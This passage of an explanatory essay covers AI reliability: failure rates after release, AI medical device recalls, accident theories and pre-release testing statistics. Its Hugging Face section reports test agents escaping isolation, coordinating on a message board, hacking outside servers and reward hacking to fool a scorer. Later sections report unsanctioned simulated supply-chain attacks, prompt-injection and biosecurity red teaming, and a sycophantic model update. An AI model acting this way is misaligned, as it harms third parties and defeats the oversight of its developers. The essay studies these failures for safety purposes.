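| 11 | 79,733 | 1,058 | 0.013 |

Failures per copy fell to a sixth, but the number of copies grew about 17-fold, so monthly failures nearly tripled. A manager who saw only the support calls would have thought the product was getting worse. The same thing happened with the chatbot conversations about suicide in the previous section, where the number of poor responses rose even though their share fell.

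Jalote and Murphy attribute the drop in failures to users, who learn to avoid the commands that cause trouble and update the other software on their machines until everything works together. In their model, a customer's failure rate starts high, and the excess over a steady rate shrinks by a constant factor every month. For the programming environment, the model gives 0.048 failures in a customer's first month, 0.024 in the second and 0.014 in the third, approaching a steady rate of 0.008 per month. The excess disappeared even faster for the two more complex products, which took more work to set up.

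Many users of an old product can be new to it. If sales are growing quickly, the average failure rate mostly reflects beginners' problems. In month two, the average rate was almost six times the rate that experienced users would eventually have.

The improvement may be smaller than the support calls suggest, though. Jalote and Murphy assume that customers always report the same share of failures, but someone who has already called about a crash and learned a workaround has little reason to call again.

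People who use chatbots learn in the same way to avoid some failures, for example by not asking for court citations. But they also check the answers less as they come to trust the system, so the failure rate may fall while the share of failures that do damage rises.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

In November 2024, Lee, Kramer and colleagues checked the FDA's recall records for all 950 AI devices the agency had cleared (*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). Nearly all had come through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route doesn't require a trial on patients. Recalls include corrections, so a recalled device may stay on the market.

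Sixty of the devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors led to 109 of these, and delays or losses of function led to another 44. Lee and colleagues found that 79 of the events (43.4%) occurred within 12 months of clearance, which they reported was about double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because AI devices are young as a group, and a device that the FDA cleared 18 months ago cannot yet have had a recall in its third year. Suppose 2% of devices have a recall every year, whatever their age. About half of the recalls will fall in the first year if researchers follow the devices for two years, but only about a tenth will if they follow them for ten.

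Lee and colleagues take their baseline from *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021), which followed devices for two to 12 years. Dubin and colleagues also treated recalls on the same date as one, while Lee and colleagues counted every pairing of a recall number with a device. A few products with many recalls could therefore have shifted the 43.4% considerably.

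Lee and colleagues' survival figures avoid both problems because they count only each device's first recall and account for how long the device has been on the market. The share of devices with no recall was 96.6% after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. The drop from 96.6% to 93.5% means that an average of about 1.6% of the remaining devices had a first recall each year during the second and third years.

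| Time since clearance | Free of recall at the start | Free of recall at the end | First recalls per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100% | 96.6% | 3.4% |
| Years 2 and 3 | 96.6% | 93.5% | 1.6% |
| Years 4 and 5 | 93.5% | 91.8% | 0.9% |

By this measure, a device was nearly four times as likely to have its first recall in its first year as in its fourth or fifth. The figure for the fourth and fifth years is the least certain because it is based on very few recalls. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found a similar pattern among 903 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, half within about 1.2 years of authorisation. The two studies cover largely the same products, so the second does little to confirm the first.

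Copies of one program are identical, but these are hundreds of different products, and some have worse designs than others. If the badly designed ones are recalled early, just as weak hard drives fail early, the recall rate for the rest will fall even if no product improves. Five years without a recall is a good sign for a hospital choosing what to buy, whatever the reason for the falling rate, but the reason matters more to a manufacturer that hopes its own device will become safer with time.

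The causes of the recalls do suggest design faults that were present from the start. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) examined 162 recalls of AI devices. Software design caused 42% of them and device design another 8%, while manufacturers were still investigating the cause of 23%.

Some early recalls of AI devices may have had more to do with the hardware than with the AI model. In Windecker and colleagues' data, manufacturers had recalled 29 of the 239 products that combined software with a physical device (12%), compared with 14 of the 664 software-only products (2%).

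Lee and colleagues also looked at whether manufacturers had reported testing their devices on clinical data, either from past patients or in a new trial. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported testing of this kind (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Because recalls were rare, the probability of a recall was only slightly less than 2.8 times as high. One explanation may be that when manufacturers don't look for faults in clinical data, doctors and patients find them after release. But the result does not prove that clinical testing prevents recalls, since companies that do it may also be more careful in other ways.

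### Do people simply look harder at new systems?

Reported failures could also be more frequent early on because users pay closer attention to a new system. If a fault affects 100 users every month, and 30% of them report it in the first month but only 10% a year later, monthly reports fall from 30 to 10 even though the fault affects as many users as before.

Recalls depend on this kind of reporting. Dubin and colleagues note that people are more likely to identify problems with a widely used device. They also found that devices on the FDA's strictest route, which requires clinical trials, had a recall hazard 2.7 times that of 510(k) devices. Devices on the strictest route are riskier to begin with, but they are also studied more often after approval.

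Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the AI devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls, and the odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high for their products. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch faster. Part of the difference might instead be due to attention, if these companies sell more units and more people can therefore notice a fault. The recall data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because a product used in three clinics and one used in 3,000 each count as one device.

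The lack of data on use could also make the early risk look smaller than it is. Hospitals take time to buy and install equipment, so a device is probably used on fewer patients in its first year than in its fourth. If so, the recall rate per patient falls even more steeply with age than the rate per device.

Chen and colleagues cite a complaint that recalls often take a long time to start, so some second-year recalls are for faults that caused trouble in the first year. Slow harms, like the missed cancers in the skin app example, take even longer to appear.

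Closer attention probably accounts for some of the early recalls. But to explain the whole decline from 3.4% to 0.9%, it would have to make people almost four times as likely to detect and act on a fault in a new device as on the same fault in an older one. That seems like a large effect, since these faults can mislead a doctor however old the device is. Ruling it out would require records of use and a method of finding faults that does not depend on complaints.

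### What airliners can and cannot show

Aviation has decades of accident statistics per flight, so it looks like a good place to check. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958 - 2025* divides passenger and cargo jets into four generations. Over the ten years to 2025, the fourth generation, which entered service in 1988, had 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights. The third generation, from 1980, had 0.14. (The newer jets' figure leaves out the Boeing 787 crash that killed 260 people in June 2025, because investigators had not yet settled its cause.)

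Airbus starts each generation's curve in its tenth year of service, so the early years that matter here are missing. Rates for those years need care because they can be based on few flights. *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2016* (Airbus, 2017) uses dotted lines for any year with fewer than a million flights. If a new type of aircraft makes 200,000 flights in its first year, one crash gives it a rate of five per million and no crash gives it a rate of zero, so we can't learn much about the aircraft from either rate.

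The insurer Allianz's *Global Aviation Safety Study* (2014) plots accident rates by years of service and finds that aircraft have historically had more accidents per flight when first introduced and again towards the end of their design life. The first commercial jet, the De Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952. Within two years, design failures had destroyed four of the 21 aircraft of the first version, and the others never returned to service. The Boeing 707 had nine fatal accidents in its first five years, although this count doesn't give an accident rate without the number of flights. Early jets were also new to their pilots, mechanics and airports, which had to improve along with the aircraft.

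Airbus's figures are more useful for judging whether a new system is worse than the one it replaces. An AI model might fail once in 1,000 tasks after two years of repairs, while its successor fails once in 2,000 tasks at release and once in 5,000 a year later. The successor would be more dangerous when new than a year later, but safer than the old model from the first day. If it fails in different places, though, users may miss the failures because they have learned to check for the old model's mistakes.

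### Updates and new settings

A jet may fly for 25 years, but an AI company can replace a model within months. Each new version brings faults that nobody has had time to find. Aviation Week's *Aircraft Reliability* describes the same pattern in computerised aircraft, where every software release starts another cycle of problems. If each cycle is milder than the one before, the failure rate rises with each release and then falls, with a lower peak each time.

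Under the growth formula, a system with λ = 1 and β = 0.5 fails 20 times in 400 hours if its developer only repairs it. If the developer instead replaces it every 100 hours with a version that starts from the beginning of the curve, each version fails 10 times, for a total of 40 failures in the same 400 hours. In practice a new version usually keeps some of the earlier repairs, so the total would probably be between 20 and 40. But if a company updates its system often enough, the system may never get past the early period when failures are most frequent.

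There is little systematic evidence on how much failures increase after an update. Electronic Design's *Stabilize Software Upgrades in Critical Systems* quotes an analysis that found many anecdotes about failed upgrades but "surprisingly little information in the literature". In Chen and colleagues' data, changes to software, production, suppliers or labels caused only 11 of the 162 recalls (7%). This figure could understate the share caused by changes, because a manufacturer that significantly changes a 510(k) device must apply for a new clearance. The changed product then enters the statistics as a new device, and its faults may count as design faults. For chatbots, the evidence is limited to individual cases, such as the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter its users.

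Distribution shift can also make an unchanged system less reliable. Windecker and colleagues describe how this happens to medical AI when the patients in a region change over the years, or when a hospital replaces or updates the scanner that produces the images. Such changes can make failures rise late in the software's life, much as wear does in a bearing. Failures can also rise when a hospital installs a device that has worked well elsewhere for five years, because it has never been tried on that hospital's patients or with its equipment, and the staff have yet to learn where it goes wrong.

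## Are accidents unforeseeable, or foreseen and ignored?

Many faults found after a release were there beforehand, so in principle somebody could have found them earlier. Sociologists who study disasters disagree about how often anybody could have done so in practice. Charles Perrow argued that some systems are so intricate that they will have accidents nobody can predict. John Downer added a category of accidents that follow from a sensible belief that turns out to be false. Diane Vaughan found that the people running a system had often seen the hazard and got used to it.

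The three views imply different precautions. If Perrow is right about AI, developers should build simpler systems or keep them away from anything dangerous, because more testing will not find the fatal combination of faults. If Downer is right, they should watch anything new very closely. If Vaughan is right, the easiest improvement may be to listen to the staff who are already worried.

### Normal accidents

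In March 1979, a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and partly melted. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) summarises Perrow's account of the accident. Moisture leaked from a blocked water filter and tripped the valves that controlled the flow of cooling water. Backup valves should have taken over, but they were closed, and a tag hanging from a switch hid the light that would have alerted the operators. Then a relief valve failed, but its indicator light wrongly showed that it had worked.

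Small faults happen all the time in a large plant. When several of them combine in an unexpected way and cause an accident, Perrow calls it a normal accident. Such accidents may be rare, but they are "normal" because a system of this kind will have one sooner or later, even if everybody does their job.

Accidents can happen regularly even when each one has a very unlikely cause. Suppose a plant has 10,000 parts, and each is out of order on one day in 1,000. On a typical day, the plant runs with about ten parts out of order. Any particular three parts are out of order together on only one day in a billion, so an engineer would ignore that combination. But there are about 167 billion ways to choose three parts. If one combination in a million is dangerous, the plant has about 167,000 dangerous combinations, and one of them will occur about every 16 years. A country with 100 such plants would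 have about six accidents a year, each from a different combination that had seemed too unlikely to consider.

Perrow thought that complexity and tight coupling make a system prone to accidents, and Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) apply both ideas to AI in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*. In a complex system, parts can affect each other in unexpected ways, and operators get only indirect or ambiguous signs of what is happening. In a tightly coupled system, trouble in one part has a large effect on others. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can teach a sick professor's class. A railway is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in fairly simple ways. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

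In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues judged AI to be complex but still loosely coupled, because few systems fed one model's output straight into another. They expected that to change, and it has with agents, which can operate tools and pass work to other agents without a person in between. AI systems also have fewer internal steps that engineers can check. Machine translation, for example, used to run in separate steps, each with a result engineers could check, but a single network now does the whole job. Bianchi and colleagues suggest adding a confirmation screen before risky actions, which loosens the coupling again, as it did for the office worker in the disk-cleaning example.

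More safety equipment does not always help, because it adds parts that can fail or mislead. Two of the faults at Three Mile Island involved indicator lights. Perrow therefore wanted society to abandon some technologies and redesign others.

The theory is hard to test. There is no agreed measure of complexity or coupling, and supporters can answer any good safety record by saying that the accident has yet to come. It is also unclear how well Three Mile Island, Perrow's favourite example, fits the theory. In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, and the operators misread the situation in a similar way. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues about the problem more than a year before the Three Mile Island accident.

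### Epistemic accidents

On April 28, 1988, Aloha Airlines Flight 243 was flying at 24,000 feet between two Hawaiian islands when an 18-foot strip of the cabin tore away. The pilots landed the Boeing 737, but a flight attendant died and 65 people were injured.

Aviation engineers knew that some early 737s tended to develop cracks in their skin. They were not alarmed, because they believed that the cracks would grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them, and that if the skin did rupture, the hole would stay small. Metal straps divided the skin into panels ten inches square. A crack that reached a strap was supposed to turn aside, so that one panel would flap open and let the air out safely. To be cautious, the designers had allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches, their estimate of the damage from a broken engine blade.

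The tear on Flight 243 was more than five times that long. Salt water had seeped between the layers of metal, corroded them and forced them apart, which put extra stress on the rivets. The straps could divert a single crack, but many small cracks had formed near the rivets and joined up.

Downer calls this an epistemic accident, meaning one that happens because engineers believed something false for good reasons. More testing would not necessarily have helped. Testers cannot reproduce everything an aircraft will meet in decades of service, so they decide which conditions matter using the same theory the test is supposed to check. For example, engineers who expect a fuselage to develop a single large crack will test it with that kind of damage.

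Downer compares these accidents with Perrow's:

| | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Small faults combine by chance | A well-founded belief is false |
| Most likely in | Complex, tightly coupled systems | Highly innovative systems |
| Likely to happen again? | No | Yes |
| Challenges what engineers believed? | Rarely | Yes |
| Teaches them something useful? | No | Yes |

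The third row follows from the first. The coincidence at Three Mile Island is unlikely to recur exactly, but every ageing 737 built the same way was in the same danger as Flight 243. The last row is more encouraging, since engineers who discover a false belief can correct it everywhere. The second row is the worrying one for AI, because developers keep releasing systems that can do things no earlier system could.

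American investigators also blamed Aloha's maintenance. The airline replied that it had done everything the regulator required, and Downer notes that few, if any, sanctions followed. Both explanations may be partly right. Better inspections might have caught the cracks, but poor inspections do not explain why the straps failed to contain the tear.

It can also be hard to say whose beliefs have to be reasonable. A piece of American health software meant to pick out the sickest patients for extra care used the cost of their past treatment to measure how ill they were. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) points out that its developers worried about bias. They still missed that Black patients spend less on healthcare than white patients with the same illness, so the software underestimated how ill Black patients were. The developers may have thought their measure was sensible,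 but a doctor in a poor neighbourhood could probably have told them what was wrong with it.

### Hazards that people knew about

In the 1970s, the British sociologist Barry Turner studied a series of disasters and found that people had ignored warnings before each one. Kroll and colleagues similarly argue that people knew of the hazards before Chernobyl, Bhopal, Fukushima and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, but that social, political and economic pressures kept them from acting. They say the same of Three Mile Island, the accident Perrow used to argue the opposite.

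Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing seven astronauts, after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in cold weather. Hot gas had already damaged seals on earlier flights. The design did not allow for any such damage, but the shuttle came home safely each time, and engineers and managers took this as a sign that a little damage was acceptable. When the next case was slightly worse, it seemed only slightly unusual. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. It can happen without anyone lying or breaking a rule, because each decision seems reasonable given the one before.

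The shuttle had flown 24 times before that launch without losing a crew. This was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. If every flight had a 4% chance of disaster, there would still be a 38% chance of 24 safe flights in a row (0.96^24).

Kroll and colleagues think much of the technology industry works under similar conditions: constant rush, a dislike of bad news, weak internal controls and a habit of treating safety work as a cost. They also criticise risk estimates that multiply several small probabilities, especially when the figures come from the company that makes the parts. Business pressure can also affect what a company tells its regulator. When Boeing added a new subsystem to the 737 MAX 8, it argued that the subsystem's good record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of safety. The version in the MAX differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots,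 and fatal crashes followed. In a milder example from AI, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, even though some of its testers had doubts beforehand.

Defenders of Perrow reply that warnings look clear only in hindsight. Downer argues that before a normal accident, nothing distinguishes the faults that will cause it from countless harmless ones. An investigator who works backwards from the accident will nearly always find a memo that predicted it, but won't see the many memos that predicted accidents that never happened.

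A warning can be worth acting on even if it is probably a false alarm. Suppose a company receives 1,000 security alerts a year, and one of them marks the start of an accident that will cost $50 million. An employee who dismisses every alert will be right 99.9% of the time, but the expected loss from dismissing each one is $50,000. If it costs $20,000 to stop and investigate an alert, the company should investigate all of them. Whether staff were wrong to dismiss a warning therefore depends on how much stopping would have cost, as well as on how clear the warning was.

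### Organisations that rarely have accidents

Aircraft carriers are complex, tightly coupled systems where crews land jets in quick succession on a short deck, close to fuel and weapons. Their good safety record suggests that accidents in such systems are not inevitable. A group of researchers centred on the University of California, Berkeley, studied carriers, air traffic control and other hazardous operations that consistently performed well, to find what they had in common. These high-reliability organisations, as researchers call them, train constantly and treat small errors as signs of bigger trouble. On an American carrier, even the most junior sailor on deck can halt landings if they notice a danger.

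This is a good answer to the claim that organisation makes no difference, but it is less convincing as a guide to new technology. Carrier crews repeat the same operations thousands of times with aircraft that change slowly, and they learned much of what they know from earlier deaths. Kroll and colleagues quote an aviation saying that "checklists are written in blood". A careful organisation can control a hazard it has learned to recognise, but an AI company may replace its model before anyone has learned much about it.

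David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned in October 2026. In an essay quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that the company had thrived by trial and error, an approach that "guarantees periodic failures". 新京报's *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026) adds that Robinson wants AI companies to copy the layered protections of aviation and nuclear power, so that an occasional human mistake does not become a disaster. Perrow would have found nuclear power an odd model to choose. Still, a layer of protection can stop failures its designers never imagined.

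### Five conditions that make accidents likelier

Arnold and Toner accept that some past accidents were obvious only in retrospect and that others happened after people dismissed known risks. They expect severe AI accidents to be more likely under five conditions: competitive pressure, system complexity, speed, untrained or distracted users, and many copies of one model.

Competitive pressure tempts organisations to release faulty systems and skimp on testing and training. Arnold and Toner also use the 737 MAX as their example, since Boeing rushed its development to compete with an Airbus. Complexity allows an error in one component to spread to others, and makes it harder for people to notice the error or trace its cause. Speed leaves people no time to step in, as with the 55,500 deleted files.

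Users contribute to accidents partly because AI looks easy to use. Anyone can type a question into a chat window, so an organisation may see no need for the training it would insist on for an industrial machine. Training only partly helps, because even skilled operators eventually lose concentration. Running many copies of the same model adds a security risk. Arnold and Toner compare AI models to Microsoft Windows, which attracts hackers because one weakness exposes thousands of computers.

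These conditions reinforce each other. A person who performs 100 actions a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong makes a mistake every ten days. If 1,000 agents each perform 10,000 actions a day with the same error rate, they make 10,000 mistakes a day. No supervisor could read through that many, let alone work out which ones matter.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that require an agent to find and exploit software weaknesses. The agents were supposed to stay offline, but they got past their isolation, worked together through an improvised message board, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private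 code repositories. They also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems. This was an accident because nobody had told the agents to do it, although a person who did the same would have committed a crime.

The test encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may have no solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board, so a task that no model had solved was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700. The agents had a great deal of computing time and rarely gave up. Earlier training had also rewarded some of them for reaching results by forbidden means, which probably made them more willing to try such means again.

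Many agents had already obtained an answer by cheating but expected that the automatic scorer might reject it. The outside investigation concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. The attack was unnecessary because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they expected.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a republished New York Times report, says that two employees emailed executives to warn that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, and CyberScoop give some of the dates of later events.

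| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Months earlier | Two employees warn about monitoring during tests | Top executives |
| Late May | Agents use a message board and reach the internet without permission | One internal team |
| June 27 | A security tool flags suspicious activity | On-call staff, who let the evaluation continue |
| July 4–5 | Agent activity knocks out a shared internal service, and OpenAI opens a security incident | The security team, whose leaders did not know about the message board |
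| July 7 | Evaluations resume after repairs | The teams involved |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | Everybody, but not who was behind it |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual activity leads to an investigation | The security team |
| July 20–21 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and says so publicly | Everybody |

On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Forlini notes that OpenAI still did not know that its own agents were responsible.

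OpenAI disputes that it ignores safety concerns. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company takes every concern seriously and has channels for reporting them, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times report. Pusateri also accepted that the company's safety work needs to improve faster. In its own account, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

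### Which explanation fits?

Downer's theory fits the first escape best. OpenAI had tested the isolation and believed it worked, but the agents got out through flaws nobody had known about. OpenAI also assumed that agents without communication tools would work separately. It now thinks the agents had generalised from other training, in which it had taught agents to cooperate. Epistemic accidents should recur wherever people hold the same false belief, and this one apparently did. Axios reports that, after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release.

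But the belief was reasonable only until late May. By then an internal team had seen agents on the internet, so the isolation had already failed. Researchers had also known about the danger of reward hacking for a decade, and some of these agents had a test they could not pass without cheating.

Perrow's concepts of complexity and tight coupling explain why the damage spread so far. A shared service connected test runs that were supposed to be separate, and several flaws that might have been harmless alone became serious together. But the role he gives to chance doesn't fit. In the invented plant, a dangerous combination comes up about every 16 years. Software flaws, unlike broken valves, are there all the time, and an agent can search for a combination that works. If one combination in a million is dangerous and 1,000 agents each try one a minute, they will take about 17 hours on average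 to find one. Kroll and colleagues criticise accident models that treat failures as random, and their criticism is even stronger when agents search for weaknesses.

The search also depended on many copies. About 1,200 agents used the message board and some 700 joined the attack, so hundreds of agents could quickly use what one had discovered. With the agents' speed and the pressure to release on time, the case meets at least four of Arnold and Toner's five conditions. The fifth, untrained users, applies only loosely, because the people in charge were experts, though they had little practice at recognising this kind of alert.

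Vaughan and Kroll et al. better explain the six weeks between late May and the attack. The decision of June 27 looks most like the normalization of deviance, since the staff saw agents doing something they should not have been doing and let the evaluation run. It would only count as that if the staff had come to see such behaviour as ordinary, and they may simply have misjudged a strange alert. The restart on July 7 has more to do with scattered knowledge. Restarting was sensible for someone who thought the problem was an overloaded service with a security flaw, but anyone who also knew what the other team had seen in May would have been reckless to do it. Kroll et al. describe the same weakness at NASA, where knowledge of the faulty seals was spread over many teams and contractors.

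The two employees' emails show how people can foresee the kind of accident that might happen without foreseeing its details. The employees are not known to have predicted the message board or the attack on Hugging Face, but they did not need to predict either to see that powerful models were running without proper monitoring. OpenAI already had a remedy in systems that read agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It says that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be too generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring during the investigation, when it knew what to look for. Even so, a monitor with a modest chance of success would have been worth running, given the consequences.

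OpenAI's main changes since then resemble the habits of high-reliability organisations. It has set clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. After a very severe alert, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27, staff let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, if the alert had counted as very severe, they would have had to pause the evaluation unless they could show in that time that the alert was false.

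## How much can testing before release show?

OpenAI's new rule on alerts applies to tests that go visibly wrong. Most tests end without an alarm. How much a clean result proves depends on how many trials the developer ran and how closely those trials resembled real use.

### The rule of three

Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer in a fraction p of its conversations, and each conversation is independent of the others. One conversation goes well with probability 1 − p, so n in a row go well with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean run would be surprising. Statisticians often draw the line at a 5% chance:

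(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three: after n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

After 10,000 clean test conversations, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. If the public has 100 million conversations a day with the chatbot, that bound allows up to 30,000 failures daily. The real number may be much lower, or zero, but the test cannot show that. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million clean test conversations, as many as the public has in three days.

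One failure among the n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n. The developer can repair the fault, but the earlier successful trials are only partial evidence about the repaired system.

The trials also have to be independent, and test prompts often are not. A team might make its 10,000 conversations by writing 100 scenarios and producing 100 versions of each with different names and details. If the scenario alone decides whether the chatbot fails, the team has effectively run 100 trials, and the bound is 3%.

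### Miles without a death

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the human death rate per mile. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise requires nearly 100 deaths.

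Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June of that year, which is close to the smaller figure of 275 million. But a single death in the record, whoever caused it, would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo has also changed its software many times over that distance, so no one version has driven all of it.

Less serious harms are easier to measure because they are more common. Waymo found that its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, a difference too large to be due to chance over the distance the cars drove. But they drove those miles on public roads, so the evidence came after they were deployed.

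### Tests that differ from real use

The rule of three assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of the real ones. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. Suppose 1% of real conversations are very long and the test includes none of them. If the chatbot fails in every long conversation, it will fail a million times a day, although the calculated bound is 30,000.

Developers often make their tests unrepresentative on purpose, because easy questions no longer distinguish between good models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a set of prompts built around cases that existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates are not typical of real traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared OpenAI's hard prompts with ordinary ChatGPT conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. GPT-5.1 responded unsafely to 15.9%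 of the hard prompts about hate, but only 38 in 100,000 of its everyday replies contained hateful content, a rate about 400 times lower.

Hard prompts are sometimes misleading even about whether a new model is better or worse than the old one. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the unsafe share of answers to hard prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies.

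Hard prompts are still useful for learning how a model behaves in a dangerous situation, even a rare one, but they cannot show how often users will encounter it.

### Red teaming

In red teaming, testers search for inputs or situations that make a system fail, adjusting each attempt based on the system's previous response. In an afternoon, a skilled tester can find a weakness that 10,000 random conversations would not reveal. Many testers are now AI models.

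SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a weakness that the biosecurity group found shortly before the model's release. SecureBio got access on October 26 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early variant of the model rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every such request, and released the model on November 17. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the public might never have noticed the weakness. But the early variant relied almost entirely on the filters to block these requests, and SecureBio could discover this only by testing it with the filters off.

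Red teaming can find accidents as well as the kind of misuse SecureBio was looking at. After several AI agents attacked real computers during tests, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) checked whether GPT-6 Astra would do the same. It gave the model cybersecurity exercises in which another AI system simulated the whole environment, so that no attack could reach anything real. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model made attacks nobody had asked for, and made them more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. (A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install.) AISI had turned off the filters meant to block such activity to see what the model would attempt.

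Neither result can be converted into a failure rate for everyday use, because the testers deliberately chose dangerous situations. Percentages that look like failure rates have the same problem. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to an AI agent in a web page or document that the agent will read. The model resisted 99.79% of the attacks, up from 96.23%, so the share that succeeded fell from about one in 27 to one in 480. But these figures cover only attacks by OpenAI's own automated attacker. A better attacker would succeed more often, and a user whose agent never opens a malicious page or document faces no such risk.

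Determined attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. In another of its tests, OpenAI therefore let attackers adapt over several messages, and counted the model as successful only if it resisted every one of a set number of attempts. OpenAI also included some attackers that were not used in training, since a model can learn to resist familiar attacks without becoming safer in general.

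Red teamers can miss whole classes of failure because they look where they expect trouble. Sheahan (2026) concedes in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that, even after extensive testing, some failures emerge only under the full range of real use.

### Extrapolating from the worst results

Searching for failures can also turn up behaviour so rare that no user would ever see it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which failures would appear at scale, using a small test in which none had appeared.

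Jones and colleagues' method relies on the randomness in a model's replies. A model may refuse the same dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once. An ordinary test samples only one reply, which would most likely be a refusal, so the model would pass. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the probability that each query produces the bad behaviour, which they call the query's elicitation probability. Two queries that both pass an ordinary test can have elicitation probabilities that differ by a factor of a thousand.

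As the number of queries grows, the riskiest one gets worse in a fairly regular way. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries produces the behaviour once in 10^6 replies, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 10^4. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase, the method predicts:

| Number of queries | Chance of the bad behaviour from the riskiest query |
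|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). The highest scores fall roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

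To check the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made predictions from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, then compared them with the results in samples of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 queries to predict misuse at 90,000, the figure was 86%. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind because they falsely reassure developers. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

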